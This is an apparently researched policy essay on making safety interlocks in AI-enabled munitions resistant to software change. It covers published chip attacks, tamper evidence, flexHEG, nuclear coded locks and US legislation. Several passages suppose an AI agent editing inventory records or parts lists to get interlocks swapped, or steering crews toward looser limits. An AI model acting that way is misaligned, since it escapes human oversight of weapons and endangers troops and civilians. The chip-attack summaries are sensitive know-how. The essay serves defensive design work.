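| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Time on one test rig at one attempt a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1 hour |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 days |
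| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 5.7 years |

A hundred test rigs could make three million attempts in about three weeks. Testing the 60-minute limit is much slower because each attempt takes an hour. Three million attempts would take one rig about 340 years.

The same formula shows why factories should check that the programming circuit is disabled in every munition. If inspectors test 60 of the army's 5,000 munitions and find no fault, the true fault rate could still be 5%, which would mean about 250 munitions with an open write path. Checking all 5,000 automatically would take a few seconds per munition.

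The formula is much less useful against an attacker who learns. If the interlock chip had a hidden maintenance command protected by a 32-bit code, three million random guesses would have only a 0.07% chance of finding it, because there are about 4.3 billion possible codes. The testers would almost certainly report a success rate below one in a million, but someone who had seen the code in a design file would succeed on the first attempt. If the chip's response time revealed whether each 8-bit piece was right, an attacker without the file would need at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

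Attackers also improve between tests. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on AISI's Zero Energy network, and a tester could not have predicted this from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there, however many runs had failed. If a run against the munition cost $168, the median for Astra on that network, a program office could buy 1,000 runs for $168,000. If all of them failed, the office could put the success rate at no more than about 0.3%, but only for that model with those tools and instructions.

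A low success rate may not protect a device if attempts can be repeated quickly. In December 2025, the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger described an attack on a MediaTek phone chip that used electromagnetic pulses during start-up. Only 0.1% to 1% of attempts succeeded, but Ledger's researchers could make about one per second, so the attack would succeed in 2 to 17 minutes on average.

Evaluators should still run many random tests, which are good at finding accidental faults. For deliberate attacks, what the testers knew and controlled matters more than how many attempts they made. Six weeks of attacks by a red team with the full design is better evidence than a million guesses made without it.

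### How protected chips have failed

Published attacks on protected chips show what evaluators should look for. Most of the attacks below needed laboratory equipment. The wiring of the board partly determines whether software on the munition's own mission computer could carry them out.

| Target | Type of weakness | Access in the published attack | Could software do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 logic chip (2012) | Undocumented test function | Programming port and laboratory equipment | Only with the key and a connection to the port |
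| Xilinx 7-series logic chips, "Starbleed" (2020) | Flawed protection of configuration files | Configuration port | Yes, if a processor on the board controls the port |
| Raspberry Pi RP2350 microcontroller (2025) | Faults caused by voltage, laser or other means | Physical possession of the chip | Not as demonstrated |
| AMD processors (2025) | Weak signature check | Highest software privileges | Yes |
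| Original Xbox One (2026) | Voltage faults during start-up | Opened console | Not as demonstrated |

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a flash-based logic chip with military customers. They recovered a secret key by analyzing the chip's electrical behavior and used it to access functions that the public documents didn't describe. They said the key could let someone reprogram the chip despite its protections.

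The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any feature to get around its customers' security. It said the function was an internal test facility, disabled in all shipped devices, and that customers could choose a setting that blocked access completely. Robert Graham, a security consultant, thought the function was more likely a leftover debugging feature than sabotage. An undocumented function that can rewrite the chip is a write path, so the munition would fail the first step of the evaluation regardless of who added the function or why.

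Starbleed is a design flaw in Xilinx's 7-series chips, which load an encrypted configuration file when they start. Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar found a way to use the chip to help decrypt the file, and then to alter the file so that the chip still accepted it. The flaw is in the silicon, so no update can remove it. Xilinx emphasized that the only proven attack needed close physical access, while the researchers warned that a remote attack might be possible where a networked processor could reach the configuration port.

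Both sides could be right, depending on the board. Designers often connect a processor to the configuration port so that they can update the logic chip remotely. That connection lets the mission computer carry out an attack that would otherwise require physical access to the board. Evaluators should therefore sort attacks by what the attacker has to control, such as a port or a supply voltage, and then check whether the mission computer controls it.

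The RP2350 results are especially relevant to the munition because they involved one-time-programmable memory. Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from it, and announced several successful attacks in January 2025. Aedan Cullen disturbed the memory's power supply as the chip started. This made the chip misread its permanent settings, without changing the memory's contents, and turn on debugging access that those settings should have disabled.

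A logic chip whose fused connections directly form the circuit doesn't load a program at start-up, so it has less data to misread. It may still read a fuse-like setting that determines whether programming is allowed, so evaluators should interrupt its power during that read and see what happens. They should also confirm that the mission computer can't cause the same interruption by switching the motor on and off.

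Exploiting the AMD flaw required no physical access to the processor. In early 2025, Google researchers showed that software with the highest privileges could load its own microcode, the internal instructions that govern how a processor carries out commands. This worked because AMD's signature check relied on an unsuitable mathematical function and an example key from a public document. In one demonstration, the researchers made the processor's random number generator return 4 every time. AMD later released fixes.

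The Xbox One is a more encouraging case because its protection lasted more than 12 years, though a munition may spend longer than that in storage. Microsoft designed the console to resist owners who had it at home and had plenty of time to attack it, which is close to the position of someone who has captured a weapon. In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to run unauthorized code on the console by disturbing the processor's voltage during startup.

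## Keeping the interlock in place through repairs, upgrades and war

An army can remove the interlock from its munitions without attacking the chip, because it owns the munitions, the depots and the spare parts and can fit a different safety module. The module's socket, which lets a depot correct a wrong arming distance, also lets it remove the limit altogether. An AI could cause such a swap without sending the munition any software, for example by altering a parts list so that technicians order and fit the wrong module.

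### A swapped module

The cheapest protection is a serial number on each module. The factory records which module went into which munition, and a depot sets aside any munition whose module doesn't match the record. This catches careless swaps, but a counterfeit can carry a copied number, and an AI agent with access to the inventory system could change the record to match the wrong part. The fuze safety board should therefore keep its own copy of the record where the depot can't edit it.

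A seal across the module's cover shows whether someone has opened it, but only if somebody checks the seal. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 94 types of seal and found quick, cheap ways to defeat all of them. A depot that removes the interlock on purpose can also simply replace the seal, because it will have its own supply.

Device attestation, in which a device proves its identity cryptographically, is harder to fake. The module would contain a chip with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A depot tester sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the tester checks the signature against the public key on file. Using a new random number each time prevents anyone from replaying a recorded answer.

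A valid answer shows that a genuine module is connected, but not that the firing energy passes through it. Someone could leave the module in its socket and wire around its switches. The tester should therefore also check that no current can reach the firing capacitor while the module is in its safe state. Neither check should run on the mission computer, because one update could delete the check. The attestation chip needs a secret and a data connection, and the arming logic is safer without either, so the two should share only a case.

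Designers can make removal harder by putting the firing capacitor and its charging circuit inside the module. The munition then can't detonate without the module, and anyone who wants to remove the interlock has to build a working substitute. That would probably stop a unit in the field but would hardly stop a country that makes its own fuzes.

Field repairs make the interlock harder to control. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense bill would, according to the committee's summary, let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. That is sensible for a cracked wing or a failed motor. For the interlock, the army could issue complete sealed modules as spares, so that troops replace a faulty module without opening it.

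### The chip that might not survive a war

The most developed proposal for hardware that resists tampering by its owner concerns AI chips in data centers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device called a flexHEG, which puts an AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about the chip's work and, if configured to, block work that breaks a rule.

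If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the signing key and can also blow fuses that ruin the AI chip. Nobody can trigger this circuit remotely, because it has no connection to the guarantee processor. Any tamper response in a munition should also be impossible to trigger remotely. Otherwise, an attacker or a faulty AI agent could disable the whole stockpile with one command.

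Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider putting such devices in drones so that states could show each other that their drones require a human in the loop or respect certain laws of war. They call the idea quite speculative. They ask how anyone could integrate the chip so that its owner couldn't easily swap it for an unrestricted one when war breaks out, and how other states could check this without learning too much about the drone. Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult problem."

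Another weakness of a device that only verifies is that its owner can stop verifying at any moment, and a statement signed last week doesn't restrict what the drone does this week. Aarne and Petrie think verification could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops. An enforcing device would give a stronger guarantee, but someone would first have to translate an arms control commitment into a rule that a chip can check.

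Munitions shouldn't copy FlexHEG's update system. FlexHEG rules are meant to change as new risks appear, and the guarantee processor could require an update every three months or so and block the chip without one. In a munition, updates would create a write path to the interlock, and munitions stored for four months without an update would stop working.

In one respect, the army has an easier problem than the states Aarne and Petrie have in mind, because it doesn't need to convince a rival. It wants to stop software from changing the interlock, and a module swap isn't a software change. The remaining danger is that an AI misleads people into ordering a swap, or that a depot carries one out without telling anyone.

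### The depot and the next model

A depot could fit every munition it services with a module that enforces no limits and still have all its paperwork in order. The main defense is inspection by another organization. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar check on chip factories, in which examining a random one in 1,000 devices would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad ones. Suppose the army's inspectors open 10% of its 5,000 munitions. If ten have the wrong module, the inspectors have a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but if only one does, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a depot that routinely fits the wrong module, but it will probably miss a single altered munition. The inspectors also have to choose the munitions at random, because a depot that chose them could pick only good ones.

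The House Armed Services Committee's text for the 2027 defense bill would expand a demonstration of near real-time monitoring of weapon platforms, including their maintenance systems. Such monitoring could flag an unexpected change to a depot tester, but an approved change to the wrong module would look like ordinary work.

The army could also keep every existing interlock intact and buy a new munition without one, which no chip can prevent. Weapons with built-in limits on attack, the "active shields" discussed earlier, face the same difficulty. The countermeasure is a rule for new designs, such as a fuze standard or a contract clause, backed by a safety board that can refuse approval. But such a rule can be waived. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the defense secretary to report waivers issued under the Pentagon's guidance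 on autonomous weapons. Those waivers exempt a weapon from senior review, though, and a report of one might not mention that the weapon lacks an interlock.

New buyers will add to the pressure. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the deadline for the new command to begin operating. The command's mission is to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply and to adapt them in use. The team setting it up is due to confer with Congress by the end of December about giving the command its own acquisition powers. A command that buys its own drones in a hurry is more likely to keep the interlock if a safety board has already approved a module that fits them.

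### The military case against fixed constraints

Officers have good reasons to dislike a constraint they can't change. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In Ukraine, each side keeps changing its drones and jammers in response to the other, so a weapon that can't change may be useless within months.

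There is also an argument about responsibility. The Pentagon told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." On this view, a commander who answers for the result should be free to decide, and a chip programmed years earlier shouldn't block the decision of someone who can see the battlefield.

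Because the US Navy was slow to correct its Mark 14 torpedo, submariners in the Second World War risked their lives to fire a weapon that often failed. When the United States entered the war, the torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its setting, its magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all, and its contact exploder tended to fail on a square hit. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews for many of the failures. Some captains disabled the magnetic exploder against orders. Admiral Nimitz ordered his submarines to deactivate it in June 1943, and the Navy didn't have a reliable contact exploder until that autumn, almost two years after the country entered the war.

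The munition's owner could face a smaller version of this. Replacing 5,000 modules at an hour each would take 20 technicians about six weeks, plus the time needed to design, test and build the new ones. If the old modules were unsafe, the army might have no usable munitions in the meantime.

The objections don't apply equally to the three constraints that the designers want to make permanent.

| Objection | 100-meter arming distance | Consent switch on the tube | 60-minute active life |
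|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies adapt | Little effect, since the distance depends on the warhead | Little effect, since an enemy can't jam the switch | An enemy may learn to hide until the hour is up |
| Orders and missions change | Little effect, unless the army fits a new warhead | Commanders may want launchers with no crew beside them | Longer patrols need a longer limit |
| A false lockout | A faulty accelerometer makes a dud | A broken switch prevents arming | A power dip ends the flight early |

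The first two objections are much stronger against boundaries and target lists, which the design already leaves in updatable software. Of the permanent constraints, the active life is the most vulnerable to these objections. The consent switch is also more vulnerable than it looks, because an army that moves to unattended launchers will have nobody there to turn it.

False lockouts affect repairs, upgrades and wartime use, and they can kill people. Suppose the army fires all 5,000 munitions and interlock faults turn 1% of them, or 50, into duds. If each dud leads to an average of 0.1 deaths among the troops it should have protected, five people die. Suppose also that a premature detonation kills a crew of three. The interlock then has to prevent about 1.7 premature detonations, or one in every 3,000 launches, to save as many of the army's own people as its faults kill. If only 0.1% of the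 munitions are duds, the break-even point falls to one in 30,000.

These numbers are assumptions, but they show why the interlock's reliability matters almost as much as its resistance to change. They also understate the case for the interlock, because a bad software release can make every launch dangerous in the same week, whereas worn accelerometers fail one at a time. Even if an army has never had a premature detonation, it can't assume that next month's update will be as safe.

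Wide outer limits with adjustable settings inside them partly answer the military case. For the active life, the outer limit would be the longest flight the battery could plausibly support. However, wider limits weaken the guarantee. A three-hour limit would not need changing if the battery improved, but it would let the munition travel 324 kilometers in still air instead of 108.

The other reply is an override that needs physical human action. The module could have two permanent limits, 60 and 90 minutes, and a soldier could select the longer one before launch by breaking a seal and inserting a plug. No software could insert the plug, and anyone who misused the override could extend the limit only to 90 minutes. For a larger change, the army could require several people to approve the release of the plugs.

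Nobody can reach the munition after launch, so an override in flight has to travel by radio, and the interlock would then depend on whoever or whatever controls the code. Soldiers who use the plug every day will start leaving it in. An AI planning tool could also recommend the longer limit for every mission until crews stopped thinking about it. The army could count the used plugs and investigate any unit that breaks most of its seals, but this is unlikely to deter a unit under heavy attack.

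The arming distance probably shouldn't have an override. A crew may badly want to fire at an enemy vehicle 70 meters away, but a warhead that endangers people at 100 meters would also endanger the crew, so they need a different weapon for that range.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The US military has accepted locks on its own weapons for more than 60 years. The permissive action link interrupts a nuclear weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. The lock stops anyone who has the weapon but not the code, such as a thief, a rogue officer or an ally, but it doesn't prevent use under an order that comes with the code.

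Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, were adopted because civilians worried about allies' access to the weapons. In 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with a lone American sentry as the main sign of US control. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who traveled with them, then promoted a coded lock that Sandia engineers were already developing. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for the American nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands.

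Many officers resisted the locks because they feared that one would jam, or that the code wouldn't arrive before the enemy overran the weapon. The Navy kept such locks off its ballistic missile submarines for decades, arguing that a submerged crew might lose contact with the authorities who held the code. In 1997 it finally finished fitting the submarines with a system that requires a code from outside the vessel before the crew can launch.

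The best-known story about these locks concerns Minuteman missiles, whose coded lock was in the launch system instead of the warhead. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the code set to eight zeros until 1977, and that crews followed a checklist that included confirming no other digit had been dialed. The Air Force later told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. If Blair was right, the lock worked as designed but protected almost nothing, because the command in charge didn't want it.

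The precedent shows that armed forces can accept a lock inside a weapon, even a weapon they expect to use in an emergency, if political leaders insist for long enough. It also suggests that the munition's constraints should be easier to accept in one way, because the officers mainly feared a missing code, and neither the arming distance nor the active life needs a code.

It doesn't show that a state will accept a constraint on itself, because authorities can change the codes and the lock strengthens the leaders' control instead of limiting it. That added control may still be a useful argument for an interlock. Aarne and Petrie point out that whoever controls the AI systems in a largely AI-based military effectively controls the country, so hardware guarantees could help a government keep its chain of command intact. Leaders who wanted to stop a rogue officer from firing a missile might also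 want to stop an AI from loosening the conditions under which a warhead arms.

### The June 2026 memorandum

US policy has started to address who may change military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. (The wording makes it somewhat unclear whether approval would excuse all of these acts or only modification.) As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

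A permanent interlock seems compatible with this rule if the government orders it. One-time-programmable logic helps to satisfy the rule because the manufacturer can't change it after delivery. A contractor that kept the only key to the consent code, or built in a license that could expire, would probably break the rule. The rule also covers an AI company that quietly updates the munition's perception model, but not an AI-written change that the government approves, which is the harder case for an interlock.

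The memorandum never mentions constraints that nobody can alter. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed," and a program office could cite that definition against any permanent limit. The sensible reply is that a depot can still replace the module, but the memorandum doesn't specify how quickly a correction must be made. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may give more detail.

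The memorandum's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 was September 3, 2026, and the Pentagon must also review the directive every year. By early December, there was no public report of a revision, so the Department of Defense's 2023 version was still the latest public text. It calls for anti-tamper mechanisms but doesn't require any constraint to be permanent. The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software had already taken effect on September 8, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

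### The 2027 defense bill

Congress may write some of these rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version of the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would also turn the directive's review process into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

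The database could show how often an interlock causes false lockouts and whether units are bypassing their modules. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

None of the provisions that the Arms Control Association describes requires limits that software can't change. A weapon could meet them with its limits in ordinary updatable code, as long as a person could supervise it and take over. But manual control doesn't protect the munition's crew if the arming distance is set too short, because the warhead might detonate two seconds after launch, before anyone could react.

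The bill has also had trouble in the Senate. The committee approved it 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, which adds that the House version separately mandates updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a motion to begin considering the Senate bill got 50 votes to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 it needed, and that the Senate took it up again on July 27.

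The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a separate bill, addresses the problem more directly. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it in the U.S. Senate on June 8. It would require constraints on a weapon's actions, targets, area and time, "which the system may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization." It would also require anti-tamper mechanisms and bar an unmanned weapon that loses communications from attacking targets that an authorized person had not already selected. The defense bill mostly follows a different proposal, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

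Schiff's wording would still let an AI-written update loosen the interlock. The restriction applies to the weapon system, and an AI agent on a contractor's build server isn't part of the weapon. Human authorization also lifts the restriction, so an officer could lift it by signing a misleading summary. CSIS argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of the AI under the restriction, but the exception for human authorization would remain.

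A law protecting the interlock would have to restrict the hardware as well as the approval of changes. For instance, it could require that no software update be able to shorten a fielded munition's minimum arming distance, no matter who approved the update. A safety board could test a munition against that rule, and a depot could still replace the module by hand.
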